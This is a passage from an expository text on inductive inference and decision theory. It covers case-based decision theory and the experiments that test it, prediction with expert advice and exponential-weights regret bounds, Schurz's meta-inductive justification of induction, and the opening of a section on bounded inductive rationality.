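Gilboa and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, case-based reasoning eventually outweighs Bayesian reasoning whatever happens. First, the agent must initially give some weight to both kinds of reasoning. Second, the agent must be fairly ignorant about the process, so that it doesn't consider one long history vastly more probable than another. More exactly, the ratio between the probabilities of any two histories of length t must stay below some polynomial in t, such as t². Third, the weights of case-based hypotheses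 must satisfy similar limits, so that they do not shrink exponentially.

Suppose the analyst tracks only whether the price rises or falls and spreads a weight of 0.99 evenly over complete histories. The remaining weight of about 0.01 goes to case-based hypotheses, with 0.006/t² for those that make a prediction after t years of data. Each year of data eliminates half the weight on complete histories.

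| Years of data | Remaining Bayesian weight | Relevant case-based weight | Heavier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00097 | 0.00006 | Bayesian, by a factor of 16 |
| 20 | 0.00000094 | 0.000015 | Case-based, by a factor of 16 |

Gilboa and colleagues argue that this is not unfair to the Bayesian hypotheses, even though each survivor has made twenty correct predictions and the case-based hypotheses now in use have made none. An even prior covers every possible history, so some hypotheses were bound to survive, and their survival is no evidence for the method.

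Bayesian reasoning can keep its weight if the agent starts with a strong opinion that turns out to be right. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects the outcomes to follow a cycle but doesn't know its length. If there is such a cycle, the history that describes it keeps its initial weight while the relevant case-based weight shrinks. Solomonoff's prior works the same way when a short program generates the data.

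The theorem is a weaker argument against Bayesian methods than it may seem. Suppose the outcomes are like tosses of a biased coin, and the agent knows that the chance of a 1 is either 1/4 or 3/4. The agent's statistical model is excellent, but its Bayesian weight still fades because any particular long sequence of tosses is extremely improbable. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that such an agent should predict the average rather than the exact sequence. Any other class of hypotheses, not just the case-based ones, would also gain weight if it always made some prediction and the number of hypotheses in it grew slowly enough.

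A surprise can shift the balance much faster. If the analyst puts 0.99 on a probabilistic model and 0.01 on rules and cases, and then an event occurs that the model gave a probability of 0.001, the model's weight falls to 0.00099. Any rules and cases that apply to the new situation may then carry up to ten times as much weight. The journal version, *Dynamics of inductive inference in a unified framework* (2013), describes agents that fall back on cases and rules after a surprise until they have enough data for a new probabilistic model. Agents may also alternate between rules and cases when the data are completely random, since a long run of identical outcomes will sometimes suggest a rule that later fails.

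*Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) extends this idea to theories that give probabilities and to choices between acts. The support for an outcome comes partly from theories and partly from past cases in which the same act led to it. The paper reports that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a market analyst used what had happened after Pearl Harbor and similar attacks to predict that the Dow Jones index would fall by seven per cent when trading resumed. The prediction was quite accurate, though perhaps only because other analysts were thinking of the same cases.

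In this model, support from cases need not simply add up. If an act led to the same outcome in a hundred cases, the agent may already be nearly certain of that outcome, so another hundred add little. This is more realistic than the original rule, but it gives up the principle that each case contributes separately. Gilboa and Schmeidler recommended using cases for unfamiliar problems, but Gilboa and colleagues note that an agent facing a very novel problem has no similar cases and must rely mostly on theories. Cases are therefore most useful when a problem is too unusual for statistics but still has recognisable precedents.

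### Learning what counts as similar

In all these models, the similarity function determines what the agent learns from its experience. A small change in it can reverse a decision. If the doctor gave the third patient a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.4, treatment B would score 2.0 and beat treatment A.

People also learn from experience which similarities matter. In an example from *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, Mary must choose between a green car of make 2 and a blue car of make 1. She has experience with six other cars, and the table gives the utility of each under three possible histories.

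| History | Red, make 3 | Red, make 4 | White, make 3 | White, make 4 | Green, make 1 | Blue, make 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first history, the red and white cars show that quality depends on the make, not the colour. Mary judges the blue car of make 1 by the green car of the same make, which was good, and chooses the blue one. In the second history, quality depends on colour, so she judges the blue car by the other blue car, which was also good, and chooses the blue one again. In the third history, make and colour matter equally, and the green and blue cars she knows were both neutral, so she has no reason to prefer either option.

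No fixed similarity function can produce these three answers. The rule adds up utilities, so the blue car's lead in the third history must be the sum of its leads in the first two, and therefore positive. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this kind of learning "second-order induction" and consider it perhaps the most important reason the combination axiom fails. They concede that their theory does not model it and in fact assumes that it does not happen.

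A partial defence is that every other method relies on similarity too. Even the success rate of an operation depends on a decision about which patients are alike enough to count, as with Knight's groups of similar instances. The statistician therefore has the same problem, but recognising this does not help to solve it.

A better defence is that judging similarity is less demanding than forming a prior. The doctor with three remembered patients needs only three numbers, and can explain each one by pointing to the patients' ages or symptoms. A colleague can then dispute a particular comparison. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that an expert's knowledge of past cases can be separated from the expert's judgments of similarity, so a computer system might combine one doctor's records with another's judgments.

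The basic rule also makes an assumption about nature that the agent cannot revise. Because similarity is never negative, a good result never counts against repeating an act. This excludes the reversal in Goodman's puzzle, where recoveries this year were evidence of failures next year. It also excludes some sensible inferences. In another of Gilboa and Schmeidler's examples, Sarah has reason to avoid a new film if Jim likes it, because they have never liked the same film.

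An agent could try to learn its similarity function by finding the one that would have best predicted its past results. With only a few cases, however, many functions will fit equally well. Mary still has to decide how many cars should convince her that make matters more than colour, which is the same kind of choice as setting Carnap's λ.

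## Experiments on choice from past cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the case-based rule partly as a description of how people choose. Only a few laboratory studies have tested it. The studies suggest that people compare a new problem with similar past ones when they have little other information, but provide little evidence that people follow the rule when they know enough to work out probabilities.

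The theory is hard to test because it does not specify the similarity function, and a suitable function can explain almost any single choice. An experimenter must either assume a function or look for predictions that hold for any function.

### Repeated choices from an urn

Ossadnik, Wilmsmann and Niemann (2013), in *Experimental evidence on case-based decision theory*, compared the case-based rule with four rivals in a task where people chose repeatedly without knowing the structure of the problem. Radoc (2015) describes the task in *Validating the predictions of case-based decision theory*. Participants played online with an urn of balls, each with a number in a red field, a black field and a blue field. They knew how many balls the urn contained but not the numbers on them. In each round they picked a colour and earned the number in that colour on the ball drawn. The experiment had three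 runs with different urns. Based on its contents, the second urn had a similarity of 2/3 to the first, and the third had a similarity of 6/11.

An invented record shows how the rules differ:

| Colour | Past results | Lowest | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 12, 1 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Black | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Blue | 2, 8, 7 | 2 | 8 | 17 |

Maximin chooses black, the act whose worst result is best. Maximax chooses red, the act with the highest single result. The pessimism-optimism rule takes a weighted average of each act's lowest and highest results, with the weight estimated for each person. Here it picks red if the weight on the lowest result is below two thirds and black if it is above. With an aspiration level of zero, the case-based rule picks blue. The fourth rival, reinforcement learning, favours acts that have succeeded often.

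Ossadnik and colleagues found that the case-based rule generally explained the choices significantly better than the alternatives. Its advantage over maximin, maximax and the pessimism-optimism rule is not very surprising, since those rules ignore how often each result occurred. Reinforcement learning is a more serious alternative, but Radoc's description suggests that it started afresh in each run, whereas the case-based rule could draw on earlier runs. The result may therefore show only that people carried some experience over from one urn to the next.

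### A monopolist with four past cases

*An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making* (Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson, 2015) tested the rule on problems that never repeat. In each of 30 unrelated markets, 133 undergraduates in Texas acted as a monopolist and chose to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units. For every market, the students saw four past scenarios, one for each production level. Each scenario listed the profit and five market conditions, such as wind or humidity. Coloured symbols replaced the values of these conditions, so the students could see whether a condition matched the current market but couldn't apply what they knew about weather and sales.

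Grosskopf and colleagues assumed that similarity is the share of conditions that match. They give this example:

| Scenario | Matching conditions | Profit | Similarity times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 5 | 2,380 | 1,428 |
| Second | 3 of 5 | 3,880 | 2,328 |
| Third | 1 of 5 | 5,580 | 1,116 |
| Fourth | 1 of 5 | 4,240 | 848 |

The case-based rule recommends the output from the second scenario, 100 units. The main alternative was the "Max heuristic", which ignores similarity and uses the output from the scenario with the highest profit. Here that is the third scenario, with an output of 150 units.

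As a control, 61 of the students did not see the current market's conditions and so could not judge similarity. Their choices differed significantly from the other students' in 13 of the 30 markets when everyone learned their profits only at the end, and in 14 when everyone learned them after each market. The next table shows how many of the 72 students who saw the current conditions chose as each rule predicted in more than a quarter, more than half, or at least two thirds of the markets.

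| Rule | Profits revealed | Students | Over a quarter | Over half | Two thirds or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based | At the end | 33 | 32 | 13 | 6 |
| Max heuristic | At the end | 33 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Case-based | After each market | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| Max heuristic | After each market | 39 | 34 | 8 | 4 |

Matching a rule in more than a quarter of the markets is weak evidence for it, because someone choosing at random would do so almost half the time. Fewer than one random chooser in a thousand would match a rule in more than half the markets, so the 13 students who matched the case-based rule that often with delayed feedback are much stronger evidence. Still, the other 20 departed from that rule at least half the time. With immediate feedback, the two rules predicted choices about equally well.

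The design cannot show that students weighed profits by similarity, because a simpler method gives the same answer as the case-based rule in 27 of the 30 markets. That method is to copy the most similar profitable scenario and use profit only to break ties. The case-based rule's choice depends on the aspiration level. If that level equals the average profit of the four scenarios (4,020 in the example), the rule also picks the third scenario. Grosskopf and colleagues found that this version often agreed with the Max heuristic and did not predict more than two thirds of any student's choices.

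The experiment bears on whether to use the sum or the average. Each level of production appears in only one scenario, so dividing by similarity leaves just the profit. The averaged rule therefore makes the same predictions as the Max heuristic whenever every scenario has at least one match, and it gives the same poor results with delayed feedback.

### Predictions for any similarity function

Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, avoided assuming a similarity function. They asked 53 students in Rotterdam to choose between two bets on Dutch property. One paid €3 plus €10 for each percentage point by which house prices in South Holland rose over the next month, and the other applied the same formula to apartment prices in North Brabant. Before choosing, the students saw how fast prices had risen in recent years for other Dutch property,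 such as houses in North Holland, houses in Limburg and apartments in Utrecht.

The computer then varied one of these figures until the student's choice switched. One student preferred the bet on apartments if Limburg houses had risen by 20.6 per cent a year, but the bet on houses if they had risen by 19.1 per cent. Bleichrodt and colleagues took the midpoint as the student's point of indifference. Comparing such figures gives the relative weights of the cases. If a change of 5 points in one case affects the choice as much as 10 points in another, the first case has twice the weight. The calculation assumes that utility is proportional to money, an assumption the students' answers did not contradict.

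The method requires people to choose given many different memories, but they can't forget what earlier questions told them. Paying for one randomly selected answer, as experimenters often do, doesn't solve this. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore gave each student a sealed envelope at the start, containing one set of true price figures. The students knew that some questions used true figures and others used invented ones. At the end, they opened their envelopes, and the experimenters carried out the choice each student had made for the figures inside. They paid the students a month later, when the new prices were known. It was thus best for students to answer each question as if its figures were the ones in the envelope.

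Case-based decision theory implies that each case contributes separately, so adding a third case to memory should not change the relative weights of the other two. This prediction held when the experimenters added the Limburg house but failed when they added the Utrecht apartment (p = 0.007). Adding the Utrecht apartment made the Limburg house count less in favour of the North Brabant apartment.

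The students' behaviour violates the combination axiom but isn't necessarily a mistake. Considered on its own, a Limburg house seems relevant to property in North Brabant because the two provinces share a border. When it is considered alongside an apartment in Utrecht, the fact that it is a house becomes more noticeable. A statistician's forecast could shift in the same way, because the weight on one predictor often changes when a related predictor is added to the model.

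In a second experiment, 23 students saw cases that were easier to classify: apartments in Limburg and Gelderland replaced the Limburg house and the Utrecht apartment. None of the predictions failed, and students contradicted their own earlier answers only 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent in the first experiment. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest violation.

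These tests do not compare the case-based rule with expected utility, because the problem has no obvious list of states. Someone who forecast prices with a fixed weighted sum of past increases and then chose the bet with the higher expected payment would also have passed every test.

### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating related quantities as if they were unrelated. In *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*, Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2019) looked for it in a problem where people could work out the probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler never claimed that the case-based rule applies to such problems, but people might use it anyway because it takes less effort than Bayesian reasoning.

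The 226 participants saw a blue board and a yellow board, each with 100 closed boxes. Each board had either 10 or 30 winning boxes, with equal probability, and each winning box was worth £20. After seeing the contents of five boxes on each board, participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell the chance to open a random box on one of the boards. The three groups knew different facts about how the boards were related.

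Suppose someone has seen two wins on the blue board and none on the yellow board, and must now value the yellow board.

| What the person knows | Chance that yellow has 30 winning boxes | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| The boards are independent | 0.216 | £2.86 |
| Both boards have the same number of winning boxes | 0.541 | £4.16 |
| One board has 30 and the other has 10 | 0.056 | £2.22 |

A person who neglects correlation gives the same answer in all three rows. So does the basic case-based rule, because its evaluation of the yellow board uses only the five losing boxes opened on that board. A version that counts the blue board as similar doesn't help in the third row, because similarity is never negative and wins on the blue board can therefore only raise the evaluation of the yellow board.

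Radoc and colleagues found no significant sign of this pattern. Prices rose with the correct probability when the boards were independent (p = 0.049) and when they were the same (p < 0.001). Among people who should have valued a board about equally, those who had seen more of the wins on that board did not ask a significantly higher price. However, some of these comparisons involved very few people. Only 15 people in the group whose boards were the same saw exactly two wins. Their median price was £7.25 if both wins were on the board they were selling and £5.00 otherwise, a difference in the direction the case-based rule predicts.

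The procedure may also have made correlation unusually hard to neglect, because after each box participants saw a message stating what the result implied for the same box on the other board. A case-based chooser could have remembered this message as another case.

When the boards were opposites, neither theory explained the prices. People who had seen two wins on their own board and none on the other asked a median of £5.00, while those who had seen the reverse asked £6.00, although the expected payments were about £5.78 and £2.22 respectively. When participants rated their chances of winning instead, their ratings moved in the right direction in all three groups, though only weakly when the boards were independent (p = 0.084). Radoc and colleagues suspect that participants could manage either negative correlation or setting a price, but found the two together too difficult.

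Other experiments do find correlation neglect. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2011) found that people tended to spread money evenly across investments despite having information about how the returns were related. Kroll and colleagues (1988) found that people ignored correlations when stakes were low but considered them when stakes were much higher.

An experiment by Charness and Levin (2005) comes closer to the case-based rule. Participants drew from one urn and then chose an urn for a second draw. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two equally likely states. In the good state, the left urn wins two thirds of the time and the right urn always wins. In the bad state, the left urn wins a third of the time and the right urn never wins. After a win on the left, the chance of winning again is 5/9 on the left and 2/3 on the right, so it is better to switch. After a loss on the left, the chance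 of winning is 4/9 on the left and 1/3 on the right, so it is better to stay. Switching after a win and staying after a loss was also the better strategy in the experiment, but people tended to do the opposite. The case-based rule predicts this if a win is above the aspiration level and a loss is below it, but so does the simpler habit of repeating whatever just worked.

### Misleading similarities

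*Colour-coded decisions* (Radoc, 2024), the most recent direct test, reports sessions held in 2013 with 176 participants. The tickets came in two colours, which had no effect on the chance of winning. Participants watched five draws for blue tickets and five for yellow tickets, all from the same cage of balls, and then set a selling price for a ticket of one colour. They did not know that 20 per cent of the balls paid £20 and the rest paid nothing. A Bayesian would ignore the colour, while a case-based chooser who treated the colours as different would ask more for the colour that had won more often.

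Participants did the reverse, asking an average of £5.77 for the colour with fewer wins and £4.66 for the colour with more (p = 0.033). This resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win is due after a run of losses. The evidence is weaker than it appears because everyone in a session saw the same draws, so the 124 people in this comparison saw only 21 different sequences.

Studies of less artificial choices support the theory more, but they have less control over what people know. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, found that the rule could reproduce how overall cooperation changed during an earlier experiment, though matching a group's average does not show that its members reasoned from cases. Radoc's thesis also examines the trades of private investors, who tended to buy shares similar to ones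 they had made gains on.

### How well case-based choosers do

A rule that predicts people's choices may still be bad advice. Radoc notes that in the urn experiment by Ossadnik and colleagues, participants whose choices fitted the case-based rule earned less than those guided by maximin, maximax or the pessimism-optimism rule. The participants chose their own methods and may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the rule caused the lower earnings.

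The two boards allow a cleaner comparison because the correct values are known. Someone who knows how the boards are related should use that knowledge. With the record in the earlier example, someone who ignores the correlation values the yellow board at £2.86. This person will accept £3.50 for a chance worth £4.16 if the boards are the same, and refuse £2.50 for a chance worth £2.22 if they are opposites.

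An experimenter can also hide a problem's structure from participants, so that they cannot calculate such values, and compare how much different rules earn. But which rule earns the most depends on the structure the experimenter chose, and an agent facing a real problem of this kind does not know its structure.

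## Following the methods with the best record

An agent that cannot tell which method will earn the most can track how several of them perform and rely more on those that do well. Computer scientists call this approach prediction with expert advice. The agent needs only a list of methods, not probabilities for states of the world. A method is anything that gives a recommended act in every round, such as Carnap's formula with a particular λ, the case-based rule, a doctor's opinion or a horoscope.

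The theory judges the agent by its regret, which is how much less it has earned than the best single method on the list:

Regret = total gain of the best method − total gain of the agent.

Low regret does not guarantee a good result, because every method on the list may do badly.

### Hannan and Blackwell

The simplest policy is to use whichever method has the best record so far, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls "follow the leader". It often works well but can fail completely. Suppose method A gains 0.5 in round 1 and method B gains nothing. After that, B gains 1 in every even round, A gains 1 in every odd round, and the other method gains nothing. The method in the lead then always gains nothing in the next round. Over 1,000 rounds, A gains 499.5 and B gains 500, but an agent that follows the leader gains at most 0.5.

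The American statistician James Hannan published a remedy in a 1957 paper on repeated games. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, report that he had forecast the weather for the US Army during the Second World War, at times by looking up past days with similar conditions and predicting what had usually followed. In fictitious play, a player always chooses the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies, which amounts to following the leader among the available acts. Hannan smoothed this reply, so that a small change in the record causes only a small change in the player's chance of choosing each act. The average regret then falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponent does. A policy with this property is now called Hannan consistent. Few people noticed the result at the time, partly because Hannan wrote cryptically, and computer scientists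 rediscovered it in the 1990s.

David Blackwell had already proved a more general theorem in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), about games in which the payoff in each round is a list of numbers instead of one. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) derives Hannan's result from this theorem. In the derivation, the list has one entry for each act, equal to how much more that act would have earned than the agent did. An agent that knew what was coming could choose the best act and keep every entry at zero or below. Blackwell's theorem implies that an agent without this knowledge can still bring the average of every entry to zero or below in the long run.

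### Exponential weights

The standard modern algorithm is called exponential weights. With N methods and gains between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Give every method a weight of 1.
2. Choose a method at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and follow its recommendation.
3. After the round, multiply each method's weight by e^(η · gain), using what that method earned or would have earned.
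4. Go back to step 2.

The learning rate η (eta) determines how strongly the agent reacts to each result. Suppose a commuter follows one of two navigation apps every morning and later learns how both routes did. An app gains 1 if its route gets people to work on time and 0 if it does not. If η is ln 2, or about 0.69, an app's weight doubles each time it succeeds.

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of following A | Gain of A | Gain of B | Commuter's expected gain |
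|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The weights are now 2 and 4, so on the fourth morning the commuter follows B with probability 2/3. App B has earned 2 and the commuter's expected earnings are 1.33, so the expected regret is 0.67.

In some problems, the agent does not need to choose at random. For example, if it has to state a probability, it can state the weighted average of the methods' probabilities. This works as long as the penalty for an average of forecasts is never greater than the average of their penalties, as with squared error.

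### Why the guarantee holds for any sequence

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the main theorem from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. For any learning rate η, the expected regret after T rounds is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

If the agent knows T in advance, it can minimize this bound by setting η to √(8 ln N / T), which gives √((T/2) ln N).

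| Methods | Rounds | Greatest expected regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 34 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 339 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 83 | 0.083 |

Adding methods raises the bound only a little because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Not knowing the number of rounds, T, in advance doesn't raise it much either. In *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, Chernov (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for a learning rate that falls over time. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 48, compared with 34 when T is known.

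The proof, which appears in a similar form in *Prediction in Online Convex Optimization for Parametrizable Objective Functions* (2019), keeps track of the total weight. At the end, the total is at least as large as the weight of the best method, e^(η · G_best), where G_best is that method's total gain. But the total cannot have grown too much. In each round it grows by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(η · gain) over the methods. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits this factor to e^(η · g + η²/8), where g is the agent's expected gain in that round. The total weight started at N, so

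e^(η · G_best) ≤ N · e^(η · G_agent + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the theorem. The agent is most likely to follow the methods with the most weight, so the total weight can grow quickly only if the agent is also gaining.

The proof assumes nothing about where the gains come from, so the bound holds for random sequences, regular ones, and ones that an opponent designs to hurt the agent. The opponent may know the algorithm and everything the agent has done so far, but must not know the outcome of the current random choice. An environment that can predict the agent's choice breaks this condition.

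Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that exponential weights coincides with conditioning when the agent starts with equal weights, sets η to 1, and receives a penalty of −ln q after giving probability q to what then happens. The weights are then the probabilities that a Bayesian would give to the methods. But the guarantee does not require any of the methods to be true, so the agent need not believe in any of them.

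This also gives Carnap's readers a way to choose λ. An agent can list several values and choose among them by their records. Carnap had worried that switching to the method with the better record would raise Hume's problem again. The bound guarantees that the agent will never fall far behind the best value on its list, though it does not show that the best value so far will stay the best.

### When the agent sees only its own result

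In some problems, the agent learns only the result of the option it chose. For example, a doctor never learns how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. These problems are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines, because a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. The agent cannot carry out step 3 of the algorithm directly because it does not know what the other methods would have earned.

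Peter Auer and colleagues published a solution called Exp4 in 2002. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) describes a version in which each method recommends an act or a set of probabilities over acts. The agent takes a weighted average of these recommendations, adds a small chance of choosing completely at random, and draws an act from the resulting probabilities. It then estimates the chosen act's reward by dividing the reward it received by the act's probability, and counts zero for every other act. For example, if a treatment had a probability of 1/4 and earned 1, its estimated reward is 4. The estimate is correct on average because the treatment is chosen only a quarter of the time. Each method then gains weight according to the estimated rewards of the acts it recommended.

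These estimates vary a great deal, which slows learning. If one of the methods always chooses at random, the expected regret of Exp4 with K acts is at most about 2.63 √(TK ln N). For three acts, ten methods and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 219, compared with 34 when the agent sees every result. The Exp4 bound takes more than 40,000 rounds to fall to 0.034 per round, the level reached after 1,000 rounds when the agent sees every result.

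No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proves that the lowest regret any agent can guarantee is of order √(TK ln(N/K)). In the paper's construction, an opponent hides one slightly better method in one of about K/2 groups, each with its own pair of acts. Trying an act from one group reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to test the groups one at a time.

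### Schurz's answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these theorems to answer Hume. He starts from Reichenbach's defence of betting on observed frequencies. Reichenbach argued that this policy will succeed if any method can, because no method can succeed if nature has no stable frequencies. That premise is false, because a clairvoyant might perfectly predict a sequence without stable frequencies. Reichenbach replied that an inductive agent would notice the clairvoyant's success, but he did not work out how the agent could then do equally well.

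Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, fills this gap by separating induction about events from induction about methods, which he calls meta-induction. A meta-inductive agent predicts a weighted average of the predictions of all the methods available to it, using exponential weights. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can prove that a method of prediction will succeed, but it is enough to show that a method is optimal, meaning at least as good as every available alternative.
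2. Meta-induction is optimal in the long run for every possible sequence of events. In the short run, its average success falls short of the best method's by at most 1.77 √(ln N / T).
3. Inductive methods have so far predicted better than non-inductive ones, such as blind guessing and supposed clairvoyance.
4. Meta-induction therefore favours inductive methods at present, and people are justified in using them.

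Hume saw that a direct argument from past success would be circular. A person who always expected the reverse of past experience could argue just as well that this policy has always failed and will therefore succeed. Schurz's argument avoids the circularity because step 2 is a mathematical theorem that holds whether or not nature is uniform. If a real clairvoyant appeared, the agent would soon give most of its weight to the clairvoyant.

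Schurz adds a principle that connects these predictions to decisions. Anyone who has to act will in effect rely on some set of probabilities. If the available methods give probabilities, the person should adopt the meta-inductive average as their degrees of belief and maximise expected utility. The average supplies the prior that Savage left open, but only for someone who already has a list of methods with track records.

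### How much the argument justifies

Sterkenburg thinks the argument largely works but needs a stronger third step. If science has a weight of 10 and each of thirty rival methods has a weight of 1, science is by far the best method but has only a quarter of the total weight, so the rivals together could outweigh it. Meta-induction recommends following science only if science has been so much more successful than its rivals that it has nearly all the weight.

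Sterkenburg also objects that the argument justifies following science only "for now". If another method began to do better tomorrow, the weights would shift to it. Schurz accepts this and replies that the same is true of scientific theories, which new evidence can always overturn. He takes more seriously the objection that the argument covers only the next event. He would let methods compete at predicting distant events as well. To avoid waiting for the results, the methods can "predict" past events that nobody used in designing them, such as ice ages about 100,000 years apart. Schurz argues that if the combined forecasts in many such contests depend only on how often something has happened, and not on the order, the agent may believe that time and place make no difference to the probabilities. He concedes that laws meant to hold forever need further principles.

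A justification that holds only for now is enough for a decision the agent can revise tomorrow. It gives less support to building a dam, which will affect people for a century and is hard to undo.

The theorem covers a fixed, finite list of methods. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold objected that no policy can be optimal for every infinite list. In a second paper, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that the guarantee must also cover a growing list, since people keep inventing new methods. Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to lists that grow more slowly than exponentially.

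Whether the bound on regret per round approaches zero depends on how fast the number of methods grows. If there are T² methods after T rounds, ln N is only 2 ln T, and the regret per round still approaches zero. If there are 2^T methods, the bound is about 0.59 per round however large T is. The list could then contain a method for every possible sequence of T 0s and 1s. One of them would always have predicted perfectly, and no agent could be sure of doing nearly as well.

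An agent can use an infinite list of methods if it gives them unequal starting weights. The term ln N in the bound then becomes ln(1/w), where w is the best method's starting share of the weight. But choosing these weights is much like choosing a prior.

In *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, Bakshi (2025) raises a problem for finite lists too. Suppose two methods have made the same forecasts on every past day, but an ordinary one gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their equal records give them equal weights, so their average is 0.5. Schurz would leave out the second method because its description is more complex. Bakshi answers that this makes the inductive assumption that simple patterns are more likely to continue. This objection seems right, and it is Goodman's puzzle again. The algorithm can penalise whichever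 method is wrong only after tomorrow's weather is known, so the agent needs some other reason to keep such methods off the list today.

**No free lunch.** David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems (1996) seem to rule out any general advantage for meta-induction. They imply that if all sequences of 0s and 1s are equally probable, every method has the same expected number of correct predictions. The first of Schurz's two replies is that this assumption is not neutral. In *Meta-Induction* (2020), he calls this prior "maximally dogmatic" about frequencies, because it makes a long-run frequency of one half certain. The same prior prevented learning in Carnap's system.

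The other reply is that the regret bound concerns each sequence separately, not the average over all of them. Take 1,000 rounds and two methods, "always predict 0" and "always predict 1". If all sequences are equally probable, each method averages 500 correct predictions, and so does an agent that uses exponential weights. But if every event turns out to be a 0, "always predict 1" gets nothing right, while the agent can expect at least 981 correct predictions. In exchange, the agent falls slightly short of 500 on many sequences in which 0s and 1s are about equally common. The theorems are therefore compatible. A person who wants protection whatever happens has a good reason to prefer meta-induction, even though it does no better than other methods on average under Wolpert's prior.

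### When acts change what comes later

Regret compares the agent's gains with what each method would have gained in the same rounds. This is fair for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts do not affect the weather, but it can mislead an agent whose acts change the situations it will face.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In this example, the agent's partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. If the agent defects in all 100 rounds, it earns 3 in the first and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 102. The regret calculation holds the partner's acts fixed. Against those acts, constant cooperation would have earned 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so the agent has no regret. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, the partner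 would have done the same, and the agent would have earned 200.

Exponential weights makes this mistake if the two methods are "always cooperate" and "always defect". Defecting would have earned 1 more in each round whatever the partner did, so the weight on "always defect" grows relative to that on "always cooperate". Chase and colleagues allow the losses in each round to depend on the agent's earlier choices, and low regret is still possible. But they too compare the agent with the best method on the losses that actually occurred, not on those that would have occurred if the agent had followed that method from the start.

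An agent could aim for this second, more demanding figure, but no policy can guarantee reaching it. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between two doors. One leads to a gain of 1 in every later round and the other to nothing. An agent that doesn't know which is which can do no better than toss a coin, so it expects to earn half of what the best method would have earned, however many rounds follow. Where choices are reversible, an agent can try each method for many rounds in a row and see how the environment responds. This may reveal the value of cooperating with a forgiving partner, but with the unforgiving one, defecting even once ends cooperation for good.

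## Bounded inductive rationality

The regret guarantees in the previous section fail if the environment can predict which act the agent will choose. This is a serious restriction, because anyone who can run the agent's program can make that prediction, and an opponent has good reason to try. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a theory that covers such cases. Their agent considers methods that each recommend an act and specify the minimum reward it should bring. The agent tests these methods to learn which ones deliver that reward.

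The theory also drops logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs. It is therefore a theory of bounded rationality, a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies to many accounts of effective behaviour that depart from perfect rationality. Much of that work concerns people, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind computers, which can easily divide 1 by 17 but can't solve every planning problem.

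### Why logical omniscience fails

The laws of probability require logical omniscience. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the laws of probability must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses this example to distinguish uncertainty about facts an agent has to observe, such as how a coin landed, from uncertainty about facts it can learn just by thinking for long enough, such as a digit of π. Probability theory does not specify what the agent should believe about the digit before it has worked it out.

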